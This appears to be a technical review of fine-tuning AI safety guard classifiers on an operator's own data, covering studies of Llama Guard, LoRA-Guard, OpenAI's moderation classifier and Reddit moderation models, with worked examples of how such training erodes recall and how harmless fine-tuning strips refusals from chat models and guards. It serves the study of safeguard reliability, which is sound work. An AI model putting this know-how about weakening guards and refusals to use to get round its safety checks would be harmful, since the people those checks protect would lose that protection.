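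Llama Guard scored 0.626 on ToxicChat before it was fine-tuned on the dataset's training half, and about 0.81 after. Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, the general language model from which Meta made Llama Guard, on the same data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the examples to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of them. In a later release of ToxicChat, 20% of the training half is about 1,000 examples. An operator with few labeled examples therefore has good reason to start from a base guard, even one that follows a different policy.

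Inan and colleagues report this experiment's results only for ToxicChat. The original Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set, which covers harms such as weapons and self-harm, but they do not report the fine-tuned versions' scores on that set. The experiment shows how quickly a guard can learn a new policy, but not whether fine-tuning makes the guard worse at applying its original policy.

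In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) at Samsung also tested their models on a second dataset. They wanted a guard small enough for a phone, so they added a LoRA adapter and a new output layer to a chat model that the phone would run anyway.

Elesedy and colleagues trained adapters on 4,096 ToxicChat exchanges and tested them on another 5,083. The adapter for Llama 3 8B reached an AUPRC of 0.90. Training only a linear output layer with the same chat model reached 0.77 at best. Elesedy and colleagues also trained adapters on 1,004 prompts that OpenAI labelled under its own policy, and tested those on ToxicChat too.

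| Version tested on ToxicChat | Llama 2 7B precision | Llama 2 7B recall | Llama 3 8B precision | Llama 3 8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model without an adapter, asked whether the text is harmful | 53% | 38% | 33% | 69% |
| Adapter trained on OpenAI's prompts | 44% | 33% | 46% | 35% |
| Adapter trained on ToxicChat | 72% | 87% | 78% | 90% |

On this test, adding an adapter trained on ToxicChat roughly doubled F1, from 0.44 to 0.81 with Llama 2 and to 0.83 with Llama 3. Using an adapter trained on data from a different source, OpenAI's prompts, lowered F1 to 0.37 with both models.

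That comparison is rough because the chat models answered a question in words while the adapters produced scores, and the OpenAI training set was a quarter of the size. The adapter results are also medians of three training runs. With Llama 3, recall after training on OpenAI's prompts differed by 73 percentage points between the best and worst runs, so chance in training mattered as much as any other factor.

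In the opposite direction, adapters trained on ToxicChat had an AUPRC of 0.79 to 0.81 on OpenAI's prompts, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for adapters trained on those prompts. Elesedy and colleagues conclude that the ToxicChat adapters seem to generalise with little loss. But OpenAI's dataset has many missing labels, and they counted any prompt with a missing label as harmful. One of their adapters had a recall of 100% and a precision of 76% on these prompts, apparently because it flagged nearly everything. If so, about three-quarters of the prompts counted as harmful, and random scores would have earned an AUPRC of about 0.76. A score of 0.80 would then be weak evidence that the ToxicChat adapters had learned anything that carries over to OpenAI's prompts.

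### Fifteen Reddit communities

Reddit resembles a collection of operators, because each community has its own moderators and rules. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 comments, half of them removed by moderators, from each of 15 large communities. They trained adapters for three general language models of under 15 billion parameters, none of them a guard. They used 8,000 comments from each community for training and the rest for testing. Mistral NeMo performed best.

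| Community | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 4% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| r/askscience | 7% | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 41% | 94% | 86% | 90% |
| r/movies | 56% | 78% | 91% | 87% |
| r/AskReddit | 29% | 59% | 70% | 67% |
| Average of all 15 | 27% | 78% | 81% | 78% |

Customization helped most in some of the communities with unusual standards. r/AskHistorians asks for well-researched, expert-level answers, so its moderators may remove a polite, harmless comment because it is poorly supported. A general model is unlikely to flag such a comment. Customization had less room to improve results on r/movies, where the general model already caught more than half of the removed comments.

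The model had the community's written rules in its prompt both before and after training, so in this case the rules alone were not enough. A larger model was not enough either. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, had an average recall of 45% with the same rules. Adding two or four examples to its prompt changed its accuracy only slightly in the five communities tested.

Some of the improvement came from flagging more comments of every kind. When half of the comments are violations, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of acceptable comments that the model doesn't flag. Mistral's average accuracy rose from 61% to 78%, which, given its recall, implies that its false positive rate rose from about 5% to about 22%. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in large communities are antisocial. At that rate, in 100,000 comments, the tuned model would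 catch about 3,900 of 5,000 violations and flag about 20,900 acceptable comments. About 16% of the comments it flagged would be violations, compared with 78% on the balanced test.

A lower threshold might have given the untuned model part of the same gain in recall. AUC would help settle this, but Zhan and colleagues report it only for the tuned Mistral (about 0.79) and GPT-4o (about 0.69), in two communities. The tuned model ranked comments better than GPT-4o there, so thresholds alone don't explain its advantage over the larger model.

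### When a tuned model moves to another community

Zhan and colleagues also tested each tuned model in the other 14 communities. They report accuracy but not recall for these tests, and they discuss three target communities in detail.

| Accuracy on | Tuned for this community | Tuned for another, average | Tuned for another, best | Untuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 71–75% | 58% | 65% | 52% |
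| r/IAmA | 76–80% | 64% | 75% | 72% |
| r/movies | 81–85% | 69% | 80% | 75% |

On r/IAmA and r/movies, models tuned on other communities were less accurate on average than a Mistral model with no tuning. Training on the wrong community may have lowered their accuracy, but two other differences could also explain the gap. The averages appear to combine all three language models, and the two besides Mistral were close to chance before tuning. The transferred models also had their home community's rules in the prompt, whereas the untuned Mistral had the rules of the community it was tested on.

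Zhan and colleagues are more optimistic, because the best transferred model in each of the three communities was at least as accurate as the best large general model. But a community needs its own labelled comments to find that model. To see whether a community could choose a model without them, they tested whether transfer worked better between communities of similar size, description or rules. Four of 135 correlations were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the about seven expected by chance, so these similarities barely helped predict whether a model would transfer.

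Training on a community's own comments did not always produce the best model for that community. With two of the three language models, ten versions trained on other communities each did better on r/AskReddit than the version trained on r/AskReddit itself. The r/AskReddit versions were the weakest in the study, with an accuracy of 55% to 65%. The community invites questions on any subject, so its removals may have followed no pattern that a model could learn from 8,000 comments.

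*MoMoE* (2025) describes a later system for Reddit that combines several specialised models, and compares two ways of specialising them. On unfamiliar communities, models trained on a single type of violation, with examples from several communities, were more consistent in quality than models trained on a single community. For the bank, this suggests collecting examples of fraud or self-harm from many sources instead of relying on its own log.

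Even in r/changemyview, where the small tuned models performed best, many of the violations they missed concerned wars, political controversies and gender fluidity. The large models always caught these. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the large models' more extensive safety training made them cautious about sensitive topics. The researchers did not check whether the small models had caught such comments before tuning, so tuning may not have caused the misses.

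### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed production report. It describes how OpenAI, which was both developer and operator, built the classifier behind its moderation service. OpenAI found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on its own traffic. The public examples were mostly short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while messages to OpenAI's models were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. An early version of the classifier had learned to associate the "#" sign with hate, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

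Markov and colleagues trained the classifier on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and finally 60,000 labelled messages from production. They tested every version on production traffic and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
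| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Production data improved detection in every category, most of all self-harm. The self-harm figure may be unreliable, however. The test set had about 5,500 messages, and only 0.09% of messages in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic concerned self-harm. If Markov and colleagues drew the test set at random, it contained about five such messages.

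OpenAI got these gains by adding local traffic to a broad collection of public and synthetic examples. A bank that trains a safety classifier only on its own log would not have that broader data.

Rare harms were hard to find even in OpenAI's volume of traffic, so Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which messages people label next. They combined random messages, messages that the classifier scored as probably harmful, and messages for which its scores were least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The share that concerned self-harm rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, or from about two messages to 37 in a batch of 2,000.

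The bank could use the same method to get more examples of fraud. The method would help less with a harm that the guard does not recognise at all, because the guard would confidently give those messages low scores and only the random part of the selection would find them. It also cannot find messages that nobody has sent. When OpenAI had too few real examples of a harm, Markov and colleagues used a language model to write some, then labelled them.

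The classifier may not have been able to serve public and production text equally well. Markov and colleagues found that academic datasets helped at the start but could hurt performance on OpenAI's traffic once they had enough labelled production messages. They also tried training the classifier to represent public and production texts in similar ways. This helped when they had no labelled production data, but with such data it lowered the score for hate from 0.84 to 0.82. They suspect that the classifier learned no representation that worked very well for both.

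They tested the finished classifier on outside datasets, including comments from Reddit and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, but did not report how the versions trained without production data scored on them. Their figures therefore show how much production data improved performance on OpenAI's traffic, but not whether it worsened performance elsewhere.

### What moderators leave up

*Crossmod* (2019), a tool to assist Reddit moderators, took the opposite approach to local customization by combining many classifiers trained on past decisions from different communities. Its developers tested it on simulated live conversations from two communities, each with over 10 million subscribers, and four moderators reviewed comments it had scored. Its overall accuracy was 86% and its recall above 87.5%.

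The result about labels is more important for an operator. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments Crossmod flagged, yet 98.3% of the flagged comments were still online, most likely because nobody had looked at them.

An operator's log has the same weakness. If the bank treats every message its staff didn't act on as safe, its training data will include harmful messages labeled safe, and the customized guard will learn to pass similar ones. The bank's tests will have the same wrong labels, so they will count those misses as correct. Zhan and colleagues met this problem on a small scale in their Reddit data, which they built from removal records. Some of the tuned models' apparent false alarms on r/changemyview were nearly identical to comments that moderators had removed elsewhere in the data, and Zhan and colleagues judged that the models were right.

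### What operators have not published

Advice to customize is easy to find, but published evidence about side effects is much scarcer. Google tells developers that if no ready-made service covers their policy, they can train their own classifier with LoRA and relatively little data. OpenAI and the Reddit researchers report results on the kinds of content they trained for, and the transfer tests on Reddit report accuracy but not recall. *LoRA-Guard* reports recall on a second dataset, but for adapters on chat models that had never been guards. The bank would need to know the same guard's recall before and after customization on harms absent from the new training data, and none of these works reports it.

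Operators have reasons for leaving this figure out. Markov and colleagues could not release their production test set, for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A list of harms that a guard misses would also help attackers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that guard models have no common evaluation standard, so each operator can choose its own test, and the obvious choice is a test on its own traffic.

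## Why does training on local data make a guard forget other harms?

When nearly all local messages are labelled safe, fine-tuning lowers a guard's harm scores on every topic. Training on the harmful messages in the local data raises the scores again, but only for the kinds of harm those messages contain, so scores for other harms stay low. This happens even in a small logistic classifier. Experiments on larger networks found similar forgetting, but they used image classifiers and general language models, so they are indirect evidence about guards.

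### Training on safe messages only

Take a guard with a single feature *x*, which is 1 if a message asks for a way around a security check and 0 otherwise. Its score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

The bias α sets the score of a message without the feature, and the slope β sets how much the feature adds. Suppose half of the developer's messages are harmful, and the feature occurs in 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the safe ones. The best fit is then α = −2.25 and β = 5.14, which gives a score of 0.947 with the feature and 0.095 without it.

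The bank then fine-tunes this guard on safe messages alone. The loss on a safe message is −log(1 − p), which equals log(1 + e^(α + βx)), and its derivative with respect to α is p. The gradient for the bias α is therefore the mean predicted probability of harm, which is always positive. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so every step lowers α. The gradient for the slope β is the mean of px, which is also positive here, so β falls too.

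If 5% of the bank's safe messages have the feature, the mean score is 0.95 × 0.095 + 0.05 × 0.947 = 0.138. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves α from −2.25 to −2.39 and β from 5.14 to 5.09. The score drops from 0.947 to 0.937 for messages with the feature and from 0.095 to 0.084 for messages without it.

The steps shrink as the scores fall, but they never reach zero. Lowering the bias always reduces the loss a little further, so no finite bias is best. *Regression and other stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020) shows a similar failure in a dataset where every outcome is 0 below a cutoff and 1 above it, so the best-fitting slope is infinite. In practice the bank stops training at some point, and the number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the scores fall.

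### Adding 1% harmful messages

With harmful messages in the data, the gradient on the bias becomes the mean score minus the prevalence, the fraction of messages that are harmful. The first step hardly changes, since on traffic that is 1% harmful the gradient is 0.145 − 0.01 = 0.135, compared with 0.138 for safe messages alone. But the bias now stops falling when the mean score reaches 1%.

If the feature is as common among the bank's harmful messages as among the developer's, and likewise for safe messages, the new best fit is α = −6.85 and β = 5.14. The slope β is unchanged, and the bias α has fallen by 4.6, the logarithm of 99, which matches the correction for the new prevalence. A message with the feature now scores 0.154, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, although the ranking of messages is unchanged.

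Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, proves a general version of this result. If the harmful examples stay fixed while the number of safe ones, N, grows without limit, then under mild conditions the bias falls like −log N and the slopes converge to finite values. In one of his examples, with a single positive case, increasing the negative cases from 100 to 100,000 moves the bias from −5.15 to −12.01 but the slope only from 1.07 to 1.00.

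In Owen's limit, the slopes depend on the harmful examples only through their average. He tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active, and found that replacing all 608 with one average compound barely changed the slopes. If 990 of the bank's 1,000 harmful messages concern fraud and 10 concern self-harm, the fraud messages almost entirely determine the average. An operator who trains only a new output layer is fitting this kind of model, so a few self-harm examples in the log may have little effect on it.

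### A harm that the local data lacks

In this example, the guard has three features: a request for secrecy, a mention of someone else's account, and wording about self-harm. The bank's log contains fraud but no self-harm wording. The values below are invented.

| | Base guard | Customized guard |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −4 | −6 |
| Weight on secrecy | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on someone else's account | 4 | 7 |
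| Weight on self-harm wording | 3 | 3 |
| Score of a fraud message (secrecy and account) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Score of a self-harm message (secrecy and self-harm wording) | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The bias falls because most messages are safe. The weight on secrecy falls because many customers innocently ask how to hide a present from a spouse. Fraud messages in the log push the account weight up until fraud scores recover. The self-harm weight stays at 3 because its feature never occurs in the log, so its gradient is zero. The guard still misses the self-harm message because that message's score also depends on the bias and the secrecy weight, which training on the bank's traffic has lowered.

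Shared features can also help. If most of the bank's secretive messages had been fraudulent, training might have raised the secrecy weight to 5, and the self-harm message would have scored 0.88.

The worst case is a feature of the missing harm that also appears in harmless local messages. For example, customers write that the fees are killing them. If "killing" never occurs in a harmful message in the log, its weight falls for as long as training continues, just as the bias did with safe messages alone. Owen notes that a yes-or-no feature that never occurs in the rare class can leave a model without a finite solution.

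### Catastrophic forgetting

Almost every weight in a neural network affects how it classifies almost every message, and no weight is reserved for self-harm. Local messages that have nothing to do with self-harm therefore produce nonzero gradients on the weights used to detect it, and training changes those weights.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this forgetting in 1989 with a small network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. They trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it only on the 17 that involve adding two. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five learning trials, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

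French attributes the loss to overlap between the internal patterns that old and new inputs produce. The problem is hard to remove because the same overlap lets a network generalise. Two findings in his review are reasons to expect less damage in a modern guard. First, networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of it must have survived in those cases. Second, in highly structured domains, networks first trained on a broad random sample did not forget catastrophically, and a guard built on a large language model has had that kind of broad training.

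### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, at DeepMind, proposed a way to hold on to the old task without its data. A large network usually has many settings that perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task probably exists near the old one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, looks for it by minimising

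L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Each term pulls a weight back toward its old value, like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ.

The stiffness comes from the Fisher information, F, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes as the sensitivity of the model's likelihood to each parameter. To estimate F for a weight, one measures how strongly the log-probability of each label responds to that weight on old examples, squares the results, and averages them. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found 200 examples sufficient for its image models. With λ = 10, moving a weight by 2 adds 4 to the loss if F is 0.2, but only 0.04 if F is 0.002.

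For the logistic guard, F is the average of p(1 − p)x² over the old examples. If the sample contains no self-harm wording, x is always zero for the weight on that wording, so F is zero and the penalty doesn't protect the weight. F is also small when the guard's scores are close to 0 or 1, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A low F means small changes to the weight do no damage, but large ones still might.

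Kirkpatrick and colleagues changed the weights of a trained game-playing network only in directions that the Fisher estimate marked as irrelevant, and its performance still suffered. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

The Fisher-weighted penalty still worked far better than the alternatives tested. On a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, ordinary training made the network forget earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left the network too constrained to learn the next. Scaling the penalty on each weight by its Fisher information let the network do both. On sets of ten Atari games, a network without the penalty never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty, it learned several, though it did not perform as well as ten separate networks.

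### Distorted features

Forgetting can also happen when the old features were good enough for both the local data and everything else. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how, using a model with a feature layer and an output layer.

A two-input example is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a message's banking content and x₂ is everything else. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it equals the correct output. The output layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at zero. The local data contains only banking, so x₂ is always zero in it.

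If the operator trains only the output layer, v rises to 1 and the model is right everywhere. If the operator trains everything, v and b₁ rise together until v × b₁ = 1, which happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. (With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, which fixes the end point.) But b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1, so the model is right on banking and 21% too low on everything else, because the output layer has adapted to features that changed only for local messages.

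This also shows why it helps to train the output layer first. Once v reaches 1, the error on local data is zero, so further training doesn't change the remaining weights. Real features are imperfect, so training still changes these weights, but less.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers with ten pairs of local and unfamiliar data, such as satellite photographs of North America (local) and of Africa and Europe (unfamiliar).

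| What they trained | Average accuracy on local data | Average accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping the training early did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point using the unfamiliar test data, which no operator would have, full fine-tuning scored 61.3% elsewhere, while output-layer training scored 67.1%. Full fine-tuning scored higher where the unfamiliar data closely resembled the local data.

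According to the theory, forgetting happens because the output layer starts from random or zero values, as when an operator attaches a new classification head to a base guard. A generative guard already has a trained output layer for its label words, so it should forget less for this reason, unless the operator's policy differs enough to require large changes anyway.

### Safety training is easier to lose

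In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested whether a model forgets safety tasks more easily than others. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one task and then another, in both orders, with 2,261 examples of each. Three of the tasks were about safety, and three were about science or common sense. When a safety task came first, accuracy on it fell by an average of 17.9 percentage points after the second round of training. In the reverse order, accuracy on the science and common-sense tasks fell by 3.8 points.

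The averages hide large differences between pairs of tasks. This table gives the points lost on each safety task.

| Learned first | Then science questions | Then common sense, five choices | Then common sense, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling statements toxic or not toxic | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Graceful replies to criticism | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

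Toxicity labelling is the closest of these to a guard's job. Training on yes-or-no questions reduced its accuracy to 53%, barely better than guessing, while training on the multiple-choice tasks reduced it only slightly. This may be because a second task with two possible answers interferes most with the step that turns a judgment into one of two labels. Retraining on 5% of the safety data nearly restored performance on the safety tasks, which also suggests that the model had kept much of the underlying knowledge.

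Ung and colleagues use "biased forgetting" to mean forgetting that affects some groups more than others. They measure it as the drop in accuracy for one group minus the overall drop. When models trained on toxicity were then trained on another task, accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims, whichever task came second, by up to 10 points more than the average drop. An operator who tracks only overall accuracy would miss this difference.

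One explanation for the fragility is that the old task's loss curves sharply around the weights learned for it. When further training changes those weights by Δ, the old loss rises by approximately ½ Δᵀ H Δ, where H measures how sharply that loss curves. The increase is at most half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights move. Two of the three safety tasks had much higher curvature than the other tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though across only six tasks. The formula also explains why the learning rate matters, since a lower rate can reduce the distance moved, and halving that distance cuts the bound to a quarter. Higher learning rates in the second round did cause more forgetting, but changing the rate in the first round had mixed effects.

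### Chat models that stop refusing

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety comes from chat models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The model then gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 31.8% of 330 harmful requests. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse in their tests. The loss was again uneven, with fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the most affected categories.

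How much safety training a model forgets depends on the kind of harmless data it is fine-tuned on. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary examples of different tasks. Training on code raised the share of harmful coding requests the model answered from 39% to 90%. After training on classifying the sentiment of financial news, the share was 37%.

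In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that harmful answers generally increased in the first one or two passes over the data and then declined. By the fifth pass, two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Some of the apparent damage came from how safety was measured. A small Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard 3, which served as the judge, marked many of those meaningless replies unsafe. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Kathleen Fraser and colleagues, in which changing only the randomness of a model's output substantially altered its measured safety.

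Studies disagree about whether training on maths problems weakens a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on a set of school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained the same model on the same problems and found that it still refused harmful requests. Differences in training settings may explain the conflicting results.

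### Why a refusal is not a label

Qi and colleagues suggested that refusals might weaken because the model forgets its safety training or because training for helpfulness conflicts with it. Cao and colleagues tested a precise version of the first idea, that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. For each of eight chat models, they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds of request using the model's internal state. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

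The frozen probes worked as well as before at the last word of the request, with an AUC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last marker before the model starts its answer. There, in the models with weakened refusals, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the original threshold. They still ranked requests mostly correctly, with an AUC of at least 0.981, but the scores of harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side.

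A chat model can therefore recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. A guard has no separate answering step, because it outputs only a label. Alpaca also doesn't label which requests are harmful, whereas a bank's log labels messages as safe or harmful, and most of them as safe. Training on the log could damage a guard less than Alpaca damages a chat model, because some harmful examples remain in the data, or more, because the training directly changes how the guard labels messages.

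*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) may be the closest parallel to customization. The paper trained a chat model to answer harmless requests that had been deliberately written to make it refuse, and studied when that change carries over to harmful requests. A bank that fine-tunes its guard on false alarms does much the same, because it trains the guard to pass harmless messages that the guard had flagged.

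A generative guard also produces its verdict right after the last marker, where Cao and colleagues found the drift. If guards drift in the same way, a customized guard would still rank most self-harm messages above ordinary ones, but many would score below the old threshold. The logistic guard behaved this way when its bias fell by 4.6. Cao and colleagues probed only chat models, so this is a prediction about guards.

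## How much recall is lost in experiments?

Retrained guards lost anywhere from almost none to all of their recall in experiments. The largest losses followed training on data with only one label or no safety labels at all, and guards trained on both harmful and safe cases usually did better. None of these experiments trained a guard on one service's mostly safe traffic and then measured its recall on harms missing from that traffic, so the results only suggest a range for the bank's loss.

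### Three guards trained on harmless instructions

The largest reported drop in an existing guard's recall comes from *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Granite Guardian, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, the set of instructions and answers that had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. For each guard, they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for three passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 190 updates.

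They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify the replies as refusals, harmful answers or neither. They also measured how far each guard's internal states on harmful prompts were from those on harmless factual questions. The table gives values before and after fine-tuning, with the internal measures taken at the last layer.

| | Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters) | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | WildGuard (7 billion) |
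|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Harmful answers | 0% → 0% | 5% → 10% | 0% → 5% |
| Neither | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Distance between the groups' averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Separation score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Similarity to the base guard | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

The separation score is the distance between the two averages divided by the sum of the groups' average spreads. The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how the guard arranges the prompts relative to one another before and after training. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same.

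Hossain and colleagues also tested WildGuard on four benchmarks of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. It rose on all four, and most on AdvBench, from 14% to 27%.

The paper concludes that harmless fine-tuning can destroy a guard's safety completely. It suggests that guards are more fragile than chat models because they represent harm mostly in a few directions of their internal state, which training can easily overwrite. With a penalty on changes in those directions, Granite refused 75% of the prompts after fine-tuning.

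### What the refusal test measured

With 20 prompts, each prompt accounts for five percentage points. Llama Guard's rise from 5% to 15% is therefore a change from one refusal to three, which could easily be chance. Granite's fall from 17 refusals to none is unlikely to be chance.

The bigger problem is that guards are supposed to produce labels. Llama Guard's correct reply to a harmful prompt is "unsafe" and a category code, which is neither a refusal in words nor a harmful answer. This probably explains why 90% of its replies counted as "neither" before any fine-tuning. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard on 100 ordinary unsafe prompts, and it flagged 72%. Llama Guard's 5% refusal rate therefore doesn't measure its recall, and the other two guards' refusal rates may not measure theirs.

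WildGuard's attack success rate is based on more prompts. The percentages fit a total of 392, with successful attacks rising from 36 to 67. But Llama Guard apparently judged the text WildGuard wrote, not whether WildGuard had labelled the request correctly. If WildGuard wrongly wrote "not harmful" and stopped, it would have produced no harmful text for Llama Guard to flag. The rise may mean that training on instructions made WildGuard more likely to follow them.

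There is too little data in each category to show which harms were most affected. The success rate rose in 11 of 22 categories, fell in two and stayed the same in nine. (The paper's text gives 14 rises, but its table shows 11.) The largest rise, from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking, is consistent with a change from one prompt in ten to four.

Alpaca's examples also end in answers such as recipes or short essays, so they train a guard to stop writing labels. A bank's labelled log would instead reinforce the output format. The experiment is therefore a severe test of whether a guard keeps its format, but it gives little evidence of how training on mostly safe labels changes its verdicts.

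### Lost discrimination or lost format

After fine-tuning, none of Granite's replies were refusals or harmful answers. Either the guard could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it still could but no longer expressed the difference as a label.

A test based on scores could distinguish the two. Suppose the base guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20 on a harmful prompt, and the fine-tuned guard gives them 0.006 and 0.002. The fine-tuned guard puts almost all the remaining probability on words that could begin an essay, so it writes one. But the score is 0.75 for both guards, because "yes" is still three times as likely as "no".

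This test involves scoring many harmful and harmless prompts and calculating the AUC. If the AUC was as high as before and harmful prompts still scored above the old threshold, the guard would have lost only the format. If the AUC was high but most harmful prompts scored below the old threshold, a new threshold could recover much of the recall. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the guard could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues report no AUC, recall or F1.

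Hossain and colleagues found that the distance between Granite's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts fell to 0.00 after fine-tuning. This may reflect a numerical fault rather than a real loss of discrimination, because about 190 small updates would be unlikely to make the states for such different prompts identical to two decimal places. A fault that set every internal state to zero would produce this result, and would also explain why the fine-tuned states had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the original ones. Repeating the training without the 4-bit compression they used would help to check this.

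If Granite did fail in this way, an operator would notice quickly, because the software that reads its output would receive neither "yes" nor "no". A guard that still outputs valid labels but misses more harm is more dangerous, and this experiment did not test for that.

Results from the other two guards do not support the claim that internal separation predicts behaviour. Llama Guard's separation score fell by about a quarter while its refusals rose, and WildGuard's score rose slightly while its refusals fell.

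Two groups can have a low separation score and still barely overlap. Suppose their averages are 10 units apart and each group has a spread of 10, for a score of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If that spread is divided equally among 100 independent directions, the standard deviation in each direction is only 1, because the squares of the 100 standard deviations add up to 10². The groups are then 10 standard deviations apart along the line between their averages, and a simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly. Llama Guard's score of 0.47 after fine-tuning is therefore compatible with an AUC close to 1.

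### An image guard trained on a policy that allows everything

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on safety labels, and it lost all recall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model for images and text that had not been trained for moderation, so the experiment doesn't show how a base guard changes.

The test set has 62 pairs of images. Each pair contains an unsafe image and an edited copy that differs only in the offending part, for example with a camera in place of a weapon. Annotators labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which allows every image, to L5, which forbids even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe. The model receives the policy text with each image.

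Piao and colleagues trained the model under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They used either supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce given answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its own answers contain the correct label. The table shows F1 for every policy except L1, where it shows accuracy because nothing is unsafe under L1 and F1 would have no meaning.

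| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
| Supervised, L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, L1 | 50% | 21% | 35% | 71% | 66% |
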